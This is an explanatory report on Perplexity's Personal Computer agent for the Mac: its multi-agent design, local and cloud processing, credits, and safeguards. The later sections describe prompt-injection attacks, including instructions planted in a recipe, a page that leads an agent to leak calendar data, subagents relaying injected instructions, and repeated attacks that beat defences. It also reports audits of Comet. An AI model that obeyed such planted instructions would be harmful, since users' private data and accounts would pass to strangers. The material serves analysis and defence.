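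Perplexity says that Comet stores passwords and card details on the user's own device, according to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*. Storing them there limits what a thief could take from Perplexity's servers, but it does not restrict the agent, which needs no password on a site where the user is already signed in. Terms.Law found that if the user syncs Comet with a Perplexity account, the company may record browsing history, depending on the settings.

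Signing out of a site before starting a task ends the session, but it may not keep the agent out of the account. When users install Comet, macOS may ask whether the browser can use the keychain, which protects saved passwords. Morales advises them to allow it so that Comet can fill in passwords automatically. An agent that reached a login page might then be able to sign in again. The safest way to keep the agent out of a bank account is never to log in to the bank in Comet or save the bank password there.

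## How the work is divided among agents, and where it runs

After a user grants access, a single request can start several agents working at the same time. In April 2026, most of their AI processing happened on Perplexity's servers, even when the files and apps they used were on the Mac.

### From a request to a result

The orchestrator turns a request into finished work in roughly five steps:

1. It reads the request and whatever it needs to understand it. For "do my to-do list", that includes the text of the note.
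2. It makes a plan, which splits the request into tasks and, where necessary, subtasks.
3. It starts subagents for the parts it does not handle itself.
4. It gives each subagent a model and the tools for its part, such as web search or access to a folder.
5. It collects the results and combines them into one answer, document or set of completed actions.

The subagents can work at the same time. In an example from Techzine's *Perplexity Computer assigns tasks to AI agents*, which covers the cloud product, one agent drafts a document while another collects the data for it. If a problem comes up, the system starts more subagents to solve it. For instance, if a supplier's web page won't load, a new subagent might look for the price in a catalogue.

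In the cloud product, each task runs in its own isolated environment with a file system, a browser and other tools, according to Neowin's *Perplexity Computer unifies different AI capabilities into a single system*.

Some parts of a task depend on others. In an example from Perplexity's help article *What is Computer?*, a user asks the agent to research five competitors, compare their prices, make a slide deck and email it to the team. Five subagents could research the competitors in parallel, but the comparison has to be finished before the deck can be made, and the deck before it can be emailed. The article also lists subagents that specialise in market research, financial analysis and news, and "coordination agents" that manage the handoffs between them.

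Details can also get lost in handoffs, because a subagent can use only what it receives or can look up. If the orchestrator's request for a competitor's price doesn't mention that the team buys in bulk, the subagent may return a correct price that the team would never pay.

### The models, in April and since

Fortune (2026) reported that the cloud product launched in February with 19 models, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled orchestration and coding. Neowin listed three Google models for narrower tasks: Gemini for deep research, Nano Banana for images and Veo 3.1 for video.

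Perplexity changed the orchestrator again the day after the Mac release. Its 17 April notes, collected by Releasebot, list Claude Opus 4.7 as the new default, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as alternatives. Subagents could use any of more than 20 models. Users could request a particular model, but Castellano writes that they don't have to, because the system otherwise chooses for them.

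Perplexity has since replaced these defaults and added newer models:

| Perplexity's notes | Orchestrator | Subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Claude Opus 4.7 by default; GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 by choice | More than 20 models |
| 4 May | GPT-5.5 becomes the default for Pro and Max | No change announced |
| 13 July | Claude Fable 5 added; users can switch orchestrator partway through a task | No change announced |
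| 24 August | GPT-5.6 Terra added | GPT-5.6 Terra becomes the default |
| 21 September | GPT-6 Astra added for eligible Pro and Max subscribers | GPT-6 Astra added |
| 5 October | GPT-6.1 Sol handles tasks at the "Light" setting | No change announced |

The "Light" setting is part of Effort Mode, which Perplexity introduced in September. The user chooses Light, Standard, High or Ultra, and Perplexity chooses a model to match. Effort Mode launched first on the web, with the desktop apps to follow.

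Claude Opus 4.7 was therefore the default for less than three weeks. Pro subscribers who received Personal Computer on 7 May probably started with GPT-5.5, while Max subscribers had used Claude in April. Reviews from April and late May may differ because the reviewers used different orchestrators, even if nothing else in the product had changed.

### Stopping or redirecting a subagent

Users can stop or redirect a running subagent without restarting the whole task, an option that arrived in the same week as the Mac release. If a subagent is pricing the walnut version of a desk, the user can type "the oak one" to redirect it while the other subagents keep working.

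This control depends on the user watching, and it cannot recall a message that has already been sent. According to Releasebot, Perplexity gave users an earlier chance to step in on 4 May. The agent now drafts a plan before a long or credit-heavy task and waits for the user to approve it. A short to-do list might not qualify, so the user may still want to ask for a plan.

By November, users of the web version could also hold their follow-up messages until the agent finished its current work. That suits a new request, such as a budget for the venues the agent is researching, but a correction should reach the agent at once.

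### A to-do list with four items

At launch, Perplexity suggested asking the agent to finish a to-do list in Notes. The four items below and the division of labour are invented, but Perplexity says the agent can use the tools in this example.

| Item in the note | Subagent | Tools | Data it uses | What the user must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Priya | Messaging | Messages, Calendar | Priya's recent messages and the user's plans | What to answer, and whether to send the draft |
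| Desk: same price as the quote? | Price comparison | Local files, web search or Comet | A saved PDF and the supplier's current page | Nothing until the result arrives, then whether to buy |
| Book haircut | Booking | Calendar, Comet | The user's free times and a salon's booking page | Which salon, day and time |
| Ring Gran | Reminder, at most | Calendar | The user's free times | When to call |

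Suppose Priya's last message asks whether the user is free for lunch on Saturday. The messaging subagent can read the question and see that the calendar is empty, but it can't tell from that whether the user wants to go. It can draft both an acceptance and a polite refusal, and the user has to choose.

The price check suits the agent best. Suppose the saved quote for the desk is £420 including delivery, and the supplier's page now shows £389. If delivery costs £45, the new total is £434, which is £14 more than the quote even though the listed price is £31 lower. A good subagent reports both totals and what each includes. It can do that without a decision from the user, provided it can find the right quote.

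The note "Book haircut" leaves out the salon, the day, the time and how much the user will pay. The agent could look in the calendar for a regular appointment and propose the same salon, but that would be a guess. It should ask before booking, because the salon may charge for a late cancellation.

The haircut can also clash with Priya's lunch. If two subagents look at the same empty Saturday, one may draft an acceptance for one o'clock while the other finds a haircut appointment at half past twelve. Each has used the calendar correctly, so the orchestrator has to prevent the conflict, either by settling the lunch first or by comparing the two proposals before either is final.

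The agent may not be able to phone a relative. Castellano's article does not mention telephone calls, and Perplexity's voice mode is for talking to the software. A Mac can place calls through a nearby iPhone, so an agent that operates Mac apps might be able to start one. The user would still have to do the talking, since the call is for Gran to hear from her grandchild. The most useful thing the agent can do is suggest a free half-hour and add a reminder.

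The agent can finish only the price check on this list without asking anything. For the other three items, it should return a draft, a question and a reminder, and leave "Ring Gran" unticked. Marking all four items as done would make the note less accurate.

### What "local" meant in April

"Local" can describe three different things about an agent on a Mac:

- Local access means the agent can reach files and apps on the Mac.
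- Local execution means the Mac carries out a step, such as renaming a file or pressing a button in Mail.
- Local inference means the AI model itself runs on the Mac's own processor and memory.

The April product had local access and could execute some tasks on the Mac, but it ran little or no AI inference there. MacStories wrote in September that its AI processing had until then been "primarily cloud-based". MacRumors reported that Perplexity's servers handled "intense tasks", while Times of AI reported that the Mac handled app control, permissions and local execution. The first two accounts allow for some minor AI work on the Mac, but none of the three names a model that ran there in the spring.

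In the price check, the Perplexity app opens the saved quote from the Documents folder on the Mac. The model that works out what the quote covers runs on a server. The PDF can stay on the Mac, but the agent has to send its text, or at least the relevant part, over the internet. The same applies to Priya's messages and the note.

The text may also go to other companies, because they make the models that the orchestrator and many of the subagents use. Perplexity later said in its summer notes that it hosted two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, on servers in the United States.

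Some reports did not distinguish between these meanings of "local". AppleInsider described the agents as "running locally", which is right about their access to real files and apps but wrong about the models. MacDailyNews (2026) wrote that the release brought the cloud system's intelligence "directly onto the user's hardware", but its next sentence more accurately describes a mixture of local and server environments.

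The Comet browser runs on the user's own Mac, but a model in the cloud still has to receive the contents of a page to choose what to click. Doolpa's *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac, an Always-On AI Agent* (2026) said the agent worked "without sending data through a cloud browser session". That may be accurate in the narrow sense that the browser is local, but it doesn't mean the data stays on the device.

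Beeble, a company blog, went further and presented Perplexity's "local approach" as an alternative to agents that send emails and financial spreadsheets to someone else's server. But in April, Personal Computer also sent such data to a server whenever a task required a model to read it. The blog also called the open-source agent OpenClaw "cloud-heavy", although Fortune had described it as a tool people often run on their own machines, such as a Mac mini.

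Server processing gave users some of the most capable models available and spared them from buying an expensive Mac. The product these reports described did not exist until the autumn. Their mistake matters mostly to people who chose Personal Computer because they believed confidential documents would stay on their computer.

### Hybrid compute, September 2026

On 1 September Perplexity released hybrid compute, which splits one task between models in the cloud and a model on the Mac. Planning, web research and the hardest reasoning run in the cloud. A local subagent handles the steps that involve private files, according to MacTech's *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac* (2026).

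The split depends on a small classifier model that runs on the Mac and checks prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs for sensitive information before they go to the cloud. Perplexity's public release of the classifier for Apple processors, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, has about 600 million parameters. It marks individual pieces of text, such as a name or an account number, and also classifies whether a conversation as a whole is sensitive.

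According to MacStories, when the classifier flags something, the user can send that step to the local model or let a cloud model use the data anyway. Hall, in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, quotes the company as saying that the system can also replace names, addresses and account numbers with stand-ins and restore them when the answer comes back.

Stand-ins protect identities better than they protect content. Suppose a lawyer's file says that a client will accept £40,000 to settle a claim. Replacing the client's name leaves the figure visible, and that may be the most damaging detail for the other side to learn. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* reported that users can review what is set to stay on the Mac before work starts. The lawyer should do so, since a classifier can miss a secret that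 contains no personal details.

The classifier runs on the Mac, but a task sent from an iPhone starts in the cloud. If a user types a patient's name into the phone, the request may reach Perplexity's servers before the Mac can check it. It is safer to leave the name out and refer to the file on the Mac.

MacTech, MacStories and Engadget all reported that users could choose from three local models at launch: Google's Gemma E4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, and a version of the Qwen model that Perplexity had trained further. Hall quoted a page on Perplexity's website that named a different model, PPLX Qwen 3.8 27B. Perplexity may have used different names or offered different models in different places, but the three matching reports are the safer guide to what users could choose that day.

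Many Macs cannot use the feature because these models need too much memory. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, which fill 17.5 GB of memory if each is compressed to four bits, as is common on personal computers. A Mac with 24 GB then has about 6.5 GB left for macOS, open apps and the text the model is working on, and a Mac with 16 GB cannot hold the model. The "A3B" in the name means the model uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, which makes it faster but does not reduce the memory it needs.

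That arithmetic fits Perplexity's minimum of 24 GB and its recommendation of 32 GB. Many Apple silicon Macs have only 8 or 16 GB, and their owners cannot add more. Perplexity therefore went too far in a statement, repeated by MacTech, that hybrid compute needed no new hardware and worked on "any Apple silicon Mac".

The local model is also weaker. Engadget asked Jon Staff, who oversees Perplexity's Mac products, whether the company had compared hybrid results with fully cloud-based ones. Staff replied that output from frontier models, the most capable ones available, was "almost always" better. Users who keep a contract on the Mac may therefore get a poorer analysis of it. This might matter when they want to judge whether a liability clause is unusual, but hardly matters when they only need to find a renewal date.

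### The fully local mode, October 2026

In hybrid compute, the orchestrator still runs in the cloud. The mode Perplexity added on 20 October moves it to the Mac as well. Hall reported that planning, reasoning and file processing can all run on the device, even offline, and that the agent can work with Notes, Messages, Mail and Numbers.

Perplexity first tried this approach on other hardware. In late August it released Portable Computer, a version of the agent that runs on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI work. By September that version also ran on Windows and Linux PCs with powerful NVIDIA graphics cards.

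On the Mac, users can choose between Qwen 3.6 and PPLX Pro, a version of Qwen 3.6 that Perplexity trained further, according to Voorhees. Begeek's *Perplexity veut faire tourner son assistant IA directement sur votre Mac* (2026) reports that more than 15 outside models are available as backup. The recommended memory is 36 GB, which Begeek wrongly described as a requirement. The mode needs version 26.42.0 or later of the Mac app.

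Even this mode still uses the cloud for some things. With the user's permission, the agent can turn to a cloud model for harder work, and Voorhees listed web browsing and online apps among the tasks that need it. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | April 2026 | Hybrid compute | Fully local mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the orchestrator runs | Perplexity's cloud | Perplexity's cloud | The Mac |
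| Where a model reads private files | Mostly the cloud | The Mac, unless the user allows the cloud | The Mac, unless the user allows the cloud |
| Memory in the Mac | No special requirement | 24 GB minimum, 32 GB recommended | 36 GB recommended |
| What still uses the cloud | Most AI processing | Planning, web research, harder reasoning | Web browsing, online apps and cloud models, with permission |
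| Credits | For the agent's work | For cloud models only | None for work on the Mac |

In the to-do list example, the conversation with Priya can therefore stay on the Mac while the agent drafts a reply. Sending the reply still needs an internet connection, but it goes through Apple's service, as it would if the user had typed it.

For the price check, a local model can read the quote, and the agent then needs only the name of the desk to look up the current price online. If it sends only that, the old price and the customer's address stay on the Mac. Booking the haircut discloses more, because the salon needs the user's name and a time no matter which computer runs the model.

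### Credits

Subscribers pay for the agent's work in credits, on top of the subscription. The number of credits depends on how much computing a task takes. Questions to Perplexity's ordinary search product use no credits.

The record of credit allowances closest in date to the April release is Perplexity's help page on credits as it stood in June. Max included 10,000 credits a month and a one-time bonus of 35,000. Pro had a one-time bonus of 4,000 and no monthly allowance, so a Pro subscriber who used up the bonus had to buy credits to keep using the agent. Unused monthly credits did not carry over.

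That version of the page gave neither a price per credit nor a typical cost for a task, so early users could learn what a task cost only by running it. karozieminski, who writes the newsletter Product with Attitude, used 45,000 credits, equal to the Max allowance and bonus combined, and then bought more. Two automations had used far more than expected. In March, Perplexity had added a live counter that showed the cost of a task as it ran, but this was little help to users who started a task and walked away.

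By September Perplexity had published a price of 100 credits to the dollar and typical ranges for four task sizes. At that price the monthly Max allowance is worth $100, half the subscription fee. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Size of task | Perplexity's example | Typical credits | Cost | Tasks per Max allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Summarise an earnings call | 100–350 | $1–$3.50 | 28–100 |
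| Complex | Report on competitors' prices and features | 350–950 | $3.50–$9.50 | 10–28 |
| Heavy | Pitch deck with market and financial analysis | 875–2,275 | $8.75–$22.75 | 4–11 |
| Mega | Build a dashboard and collect data for it | 2,400–9,800 | $24–$98 | 1–4 |

The page is inconsistent about the cost of light tasks. Its summary at the top lists about 15 to 70 credits (15 to 70 cents), while its table starts at 100 credits. The difference is large for anyone who uses the agent every day.

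If the four-item to-do list counts as a light task, running one like it every day for 30 days would use 3,000 to 10,500 credits according to the table, or $30 to $105. A Max subscriber's credits would usually cover this, but would fall 500 short at the 10,500 maximum. A Pro subscriber without bonus credits would pay the full amount on top of the $20 subscription. Under the lower range, the same month would cost $4.50 to $21.

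These figures are only a rough guide to April, when the price and the models may have been different. A list with a difficult item could also count as a complex task. For example, comparing every standing desk on the market would start more subagents and use more credits than checking one desk.

The choice of model also affects the cost. In August Perplexity reported that xAI's Grok 4.6 matched Claude Fable 5 on the WANDR benchmark, with Grok costing $7.58 a task and Claude $20.30. These are benchmark costs, not credit charges, but they show how much a user might save by assigning routine work to a cheaper model.

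When credits run out, tasks pause and new ones cannot start. If the agent had answered Priya but not yet booked the haircut, the booking would wait until the user bought credits or the monthly allowance renewed, and the appointment could be gone by then. Automatic top-ups prevent these pauses, but they are off unless the user turns them on, and Max accounts have a default limit of $200 a month on credit purchases.

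Perplexity restores credits when a task fails because of an error on its side. It does not refund credits for a finished task the user is unhappy with, or credits already spent on a task the user stops. Clarifying a vague item like "Book haircut" before work begins is therefore cheaper than stopping a subagent after it has gone wrong.

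## What the safeguards cover, and what they do not

An agent that can send messages, change files and place orders can do harm, either through its own mistakes or because somebody else's text has misled it. Perplexity's case that Personal Computer is safe to use rests on four claims, which MacDailyNews reported on launch day:

1. The agent handles files in a secure sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can reach or change.
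2. It involves the user before it takes a sensitive action.
3. Its actions are auditable, so the user can check afterwards what it did.
4. Its actions are reversible, so the user can put things back as they were.

Perplexity concludes that the user stays in control, which could mean that the user can prevent a bad action or only that the user can discover and repair one. Approval can prevent harm, while a log and an undo function help only after something has gone wrong. The sandbox works even when the user isn't paying attention, but it protects only against what happens inside it.

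### The sandbox

Accounts differ on what the agent does in the sandbox. Castellano writes that it "executes actions" there, while MacRumors reported in May that it creates files there. MacRumors' description is narrower and fits the product better.

Suppose a user asks for a chart of the household bills, and the agent writes a short program to read the figures and draw the chart. If a bug makes the program delete everything in its folder, a sandbox can ensure that the folder holds only copies. The user loses a few minutes' work but keeps the original bills. This protection is valuable because agents run a lot of code that no person has checked.

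However, most of the tasks Perplexity advertised have effects outside the sandbox. The agent has to rename the real files to sort the Downloads folder, and it has to send a message from the user's account to answer a friend. A sandbox that blocked those actions would also prevent the agent from completing the tasks.

A sandbox could still control what passes in and out. For example, it might let the agent return one finished spreadsheet to the Mac but change nothing else there. Castellano doesn't describe where the boundary lies, so it is unclear how much of this control the April version had.

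Perplexity's own researchers favour strong isolation for agents that operate a desktop. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers recommend a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) or a similar container with few privileges. On an everyday laptop, Personal Computer instead operates the user's own desktop. The dedicated Mac mini that Perplexity promoted in March comes closer to the recommendation, provided its owner keeps private files and accounts off it.

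Isolating a program from the Mac does not necessarily isolate it from the internet. In its notes of 27 March, collected by Releasebot, Perplexity announced new settings that let enterprise administrators control internet access in its cloud sandboxes. Programs in those sandboxes could therefore go online unless an administrator restricted them.

Perplexity explained its sandbox more fully on 15 July, when it introduced a platform called SPACE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026). *What Is Perplexity SPACE?* (Karo, 2026) describes virtual machines, regular snapshots of their contents, and controls that keep login credentials outside the sandbox. Perplexity says all Computer sessions now run on SPACE.

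*Perplexity unveils SPACE, a secure sandbox platform for AI agents* quotes the company as saying it can also create and restore these sandboxes quickly. Restoring a sandbox brings back the files inside it, but does not by itself bring back a document that the agent has overwritten on the Mac. The announcement also dates from July, so it does not show what protected users in April.

### Approval, and what counts as "sensitive"

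An approval requires the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. Li and colleagues count human confirmation among the most mature defences in use. It works best when ordinary program code, rather than the AI model, stops every message or deletion and shows the user exactly what is about to happen. Before a message goes to Priya, for example, the user sees her name and the text "See you at one", and can still refuse to send it.

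Perplexity promised approval for every sensitive action in its March notes, but it did not define "sensitive" there. Castellano's help article also leaves the word undefined. It could cover any of these:

- actions that affect other people, such as sending an email
- actions that are hard to reverse, such as overwriting a document
- actions that cost money
- actions that involve private information, including just reading it

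These definitions lead to different results. Renaming a scanned medical letter affects nobody else, costs nothing and is easy to reverse. But to choose a good name, the agent may have to read the letter and send its text to a server. It would have to ask for permission only under the last definition.

In its June notes, under the heading of sensitive steps, Perplexity suggests telling the agent to draft an email and wait for approval before sending it. Sending email is therefore probably a sensitive step, but the example does not show that the agent would pause without being told to. Until Perplexity publishes a definition, users who want to be asked for approval are safer saying so in the request.

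Li and colleagues warn that people who get frequent approval requests may start approving them without reading. If every file rename needed approval, renaming 200 files in a Downloads folder would produce 200 requests, and few people would read the last fifty carefully. A single list of all 200 changes would be quicker to check, but one bad entry could easily go unnoticed.

The researchers suggest letting users set a risk threshold. The software would ask only about actions above it and regularly summarize the rest. This would reduce interruptions, but it would also make the user's protection depend on the software's estimate of the risk. If an agent does not know that a spreadsheet depends on a file, it may rate moving that file as harmless.

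### Logs

In March Perplexity promised a "full audit trail". The most useful version of this log would list every action with the time, the file or app, the subagent responsible and any approval the user gave. If a user couldn't find a contract after the agent tidied a folder, they could look up where it went. After a leak, the log could help show which files the agent had opened.

Neither the March notes nor Castellano's article specifies which of these details Perplexity records. An "audit trail" could be a list of finished tasks or a much more useful record of every file the agent read.

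Even a complete log does not prevent harm, and it helps only if someone reads it. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity wants Mac mini to be your AI project manager* made this objection in March about both the audit trail and the promised kill switch, which shuts the agent down immediately. Both rely on the user to notice trouble. If a message from the agent alerts the user to a problem, that message has already been sent, and the kill switch can only stop later ones.

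Having several agents also makes a log harder to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a decision may pass through multiple agents, temporary files and repeated attempts. Suppose a messaging subagent tells a customer the wrong price because a research subagent misread a web page. The log entry for the message looks normal apart from the price. To find the cause, the user needs a log that connects the message to the earlier misreading.

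### Reversing an action

For files, "reversible" could mean that the app saves the previous version before every change and restores it on request. That would repair most mistakes in a badly sorted folder. It could also mean only that the user can rename a file back by hand, as with any program.

heise online reported Perplexity's claim but added that tests would have to establish how undo worked in practice. Li and colleagues also had reason for caution. Five weeks before the Mac release, they warned that agents' file tools can cause "unintended changes that are difficult to reverse".

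The agent's changes become harder to reverse over time. Suppose the agent shortens a report on Monday, the user adds a page on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the user notices that the agent removed an important paragraph. Restoring the original would bring the paragraph back but delete the new page, so the user has to combine the two versions.

Some actions cannot be undone. If the agent wrongly tells Priya that the user can't come to lunch, the user can send a correction, but Priya has already read the first message and may have invited someone else. Perplexity's claim is reasonable for many changes to files, but wrong if applied to everything the agent can do.

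### Five actions compared

The table shows how the four safeguards apply to five things Personal Computer might do. The approval column is based on what Perplexity has published, and the other columns are inferred from how such actions normally work.

| Action | What the sandbox limits | Is approval documented? | What a log could record | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | Nothing, once the agent changes the file on the Mac | Not specifically | Both names, the folder and the time | Yes, if the old name is known |
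| Overwrite a document | Damage to a working copy, but not to the original once the agent saves over it | Not specifically | The file, the time and perhaps the old text | Only if an earlier copy exists |
| Send an iMessage | Nothing, once Messages sends it | Not by name, though sending probably counts as "sensitive" | The recipient, text and time | No; even a retracted message stays in its reader's memory |
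| Delete an email | Nothing in the real mailbox | Not specifically | The sender, subject and time | Usually, until the deletion becomes permanent |
| Submit a web form | Nothing, once the website receives it | In Comet, before "important or sensitive" actions | The website, the entries and the time | Only if the website allows it, and it may keep the information |

Approval matters most for the iMessage and the web form, because the other three safeguards can neither stop them nor fully repair the result. For the overwritten document, an earlier copy matters more than the log, because a log entry may accurately record that the agent edited a cover letter at 14:05 without containing the paragraphs it deleted.

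### Prompt injection

An agent can also do the wrong thing because of a prompt injection, in which it treats text that someone else wrote in a message, file or web page as an instruction from its user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize a downloaded soup recipe that includes an instruction for any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "parsley". If the agent complies, the writer of the recipe has controlled part of its work. This is harmless, but the same weakness could let a stranger influence which file the agent opens or what it sends.

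Incoming messages are harder to handle. A friend might write, "Ask your assistant to put pineapple on the shopping list," and the user may be happy for the agent to do it. Perplexity advertised replying to messages as a task for Personal Computer, so the agent has to work out which requests in them the user would want it to carry out, rather than ignore them all.

Conventional programs try to keep commands separate from data. A spreadsheet program, for example, does not delete a file because a cell contains the words "delete this file". Li and colleagues explain that a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside text as one continuous sequence. Special markers label the parts, and training teaches the model to give some parts priority, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will do so.

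### Private data, outside text and a way to send

Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information. Removing any one of these limits the damage:

- Without private data, a misled agent may send something foolish, but it has no secrets to reveal.
- Without outside text, the agent can still make mistakes, but strangers have no way to instruct it.
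- Without a way to send information, it may write a misleading summary, but the private data stays where it was.

Perplexity's launch example of completing a to-do list combines all three. The agent may read a message from Priya, open a saved quote, look at a supplier's website and send a reply. Submitting a web form or attaching a file also counts as sending. Li and colleagues describe a web page that leads a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and pass the entries to an attacker.

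Dividing the work among subagents does not necessarily solve this. Li and colleagues warn that an agent with few privileges can persuade one with more to act for it. For example, a research subagent with no access to the user's messages might return a supplier's price along with an instruction it found on the page. If the orchestrator follows that instruction, the limits on the research subagent give little protection.

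A user can reduce the risk by handling an unfamiliar document in a separate task that needs no private files or messages. This helps only partly, because macOS permissions apply to the app and carry over from one task to the next.

### The defences in Perplexity's March paper

Perplexity's researchers wrote their paper for the US standards agency NIST and dated it 9 March, two days before the company announced Personal Computer. They recommend several layers of defence because an attacker who adapts can get past any single layer.

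| Defence | How it works | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Screening incoming text | A detector looks for injections before the main model reads the text | False alarms, delay and cost |
| Training the model | The model learns to give the developer's and user's instructions priority | The model has learned a habit, and nothing enforces it |
| Separating the plan from outside text | One model plans from the user's request, while another reads the untrusted text | Developers must know in advance which sequences of steps are legitimate |
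| Fixed rules in ordinary code | The software blocks forbidden tools or limits deletions and payments, whatever the model decides | Detailed rules are hard to write, check and maintain |

The researchers use a system called CaMeL as their example of separating the plan from outside text. Its planning model receives only the trusted request and writes out the steps. A second model reads emails and web pages, and the software tracks the data that comes from them so that it can't influence privileged actions.

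This defence suits a precise request such as "send Priya the address of the restaurant on this page". The plan fixes the recipient before any model reads the page, so text on the page can change the address but can't redirect the message to someone else. The defence is much harder to apply to the open-ended requests that make Personal Computer convenient, such as "do my to-do list". That request contains almost no plan, so the agent has to read the note, and often other people's messages, to find out what the work is.

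Li and colleagues argue that every agent system needs at least one layer of fixed rules. For example, a rule that no task may delete more than ten files without approval would hold even if an injection had completely misled the model. But their advice is general, and they do not say which of these defences Personal Computer uses.

Perplexity later released a tool of this kind called Numbat, which it announced in the summer. Numbat lets companies' security teams watch AI coding agents and block risky actions, such as access to sensitive files, before they happen. Perplexity did not present it as part of Personal Computer.

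### BrowseSafe, Perplexity's injection detector

Perplexity has published more about screening web pages than about its other defences. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of test attacks hidden in realistic web pages, focusing on attacks that could change an agent's actions as well as its words.

The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported that Perplexity's detector caught 91% of attacks, compared with 85% for GPT-5 and 35% for the smaller PromptGuard-2. The article's chart caption calls the measure an F1 score, which combines missed attacks with false alarms. The article also said that nearly 10% of attacks still got through and called this unacceptable for real use, but that figure is right only if the 91% is a detection rate.

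In October 2026 the researchers published a larger test and a new pair of detectors in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages, each made up of a page with an injection and the same page without it. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a real website that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injections unchanged but replaced names, brands and other identifying details on the pages around them.

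Three AI models classified each page twice, and a page counted as containing an injection if at least four of the six votes were for that label. People also inspected about a tenth of the rewritten pages.

Pairing each attacked page with a clean twin helps the detector learn to recognise the attack itself. If attacked pages came mostly from forums and clean ones from newspapers, a detector could score well just by recognising forums. During training, the new detector has to classify each page correctly and score the attacked page higher than its clean twin by a set margin. With a margin of 1, scores of 2.3 and 0.4 would be far enough apart, but scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would bring a penalty.

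The detectors are small, with 0.8 billion parameters each. One reads text and the other reads screenshots. In the results below, the share of missed attacks is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| What the detector reads | F1 score (100 is perfect) | Attacks missed | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML, the page's source code | 98.29 | About 2% | 1.35% |
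| Markdown, a simplified text version | 93.26 | About 6% | 7.40% |
| Accessibility tree, a structured list of text and controls | 92.98 | About 8% | 5.77% |
| Screenshot | 93.32 | About 7% | 6.08% |

Among the general-purpose models tested, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score on text. It missed about 3.5% of attacks in HTML but wrongly flagged 14% of clean pages. Perplexity's text detector costs roughly $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the leading general models cost between $18.95 and $180.61.

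When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection and agents read 10,000 pages as HTML. The detector would catch nearly all ten attacks but also flag about 135 clean pages, so roughly 14 out of every 15 warnings would be false. If the agent skipped every flagged page, it would abandon many legitimate tasks. If it asked the user each time, the user would soon get used to clicking "allow".

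Chen and colleagues also tested repeated attacks. Their software revised each failed injection based on the target model's response, for up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose from 0.49% of tasks to 65% against GPT-5.5, and from about 2% to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file, succeeded less often even with revision, at 29% against GPT-5.5 and 8% against Claude Sonnet 5.

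GPT-5.5 became the default orchestrator in May, so its result is relevant to people who used Personal Computer in the following months. But the researchers attacked the model in a test environment, without any defences Perplexity may have added in the product.

A model can also recognise an attack and still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when the researchers asked separately. Asking the orchestrator to watch for suspicious text is therefore not enough, because something also has to act on the warning.

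All these tests used web pages, but an agent that also reads iMessages and PDFs in Downloads needs protection there too. The tests don't measure how well the detector would handle those sources, where the wording and layout are different.

### What researchers found in Comet

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes an April 2025 test that Perplexity commissioned, in which prompt injection exposed private Gmail data. Perplexity's security lead responded that the work had helped the company close the gaps before launch.

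*Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the security company Zenity Labs discovered a later flaw in Comet that could have given attackers access to files on a user's computer. According to CyberScoop, Zenity reported the flaw to Perplexity in 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix in February 2026, two months before the Mac release.

These findings are relevant to Personal Computer only where it shares components with Comet. A weakness in Comet's agent could affect Personal Computer when it uses Comet to fill in a form, but renaming a file in a connected folder may not involve the browser. Perplexity had already fixed these flaws, so the findings are not evidence that the April release contained them.

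As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a security incident specific to Personal Computer. That is mildly reassuring, but a user might never notice that an agent had sent something it shouldn't have, and companies do not always publish what they discover.

### Reservations at launch, and later controls

In April, AppleInsider acknowledged the approvals and logs but remained wary. It noted that the agent could change data in several apps without the user stepping in at every stage, and that users still had to trust an always-on program with broad access. heise online used the caption "Usage requires courage" for its picture of the product's logo.

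On 4 May, Perplexity added plan previews, which give users more opportunities to step in on long or costly tasks, but not necessarily on risky ones. Sending an ill-judged message is quick and cheap, so a user might get a preview for a long research report but none for the message.

On the same day, the company introduced file comparisons, which show in the conversation what text the agent added and removed when it edited a file. With the shortened cover letter, the user would see the missing paragraphs at once and could copy them back. The comparison appears only after the edit, so it helps users repair a bad edit more than prevent one. People on the Max plan had been using Personal Computer for 18 days when the company added this feature.

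In June, Perplexity moved confirmations, clarifying questions and sign-in requests into the box where users type. This makes them easier to find but does not settle which actions require confirmation.

The most precise control, added on 24 August, lets users set a connector's tool to "Always ask". When the agent tries to use that tool, the user can approve that one action, allow the tool for the rest of the conversation, or refuse. Someone who uses the Gmail connector can therefore require approval for sending email, whether or not sending would otherwise count as "sensitive".

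Perplexity described the setting for connectors but did not mention native apps. Choosing "Always ask" for the Slack connector therefore may not apply when the agent operates the Slack app on the Mac.

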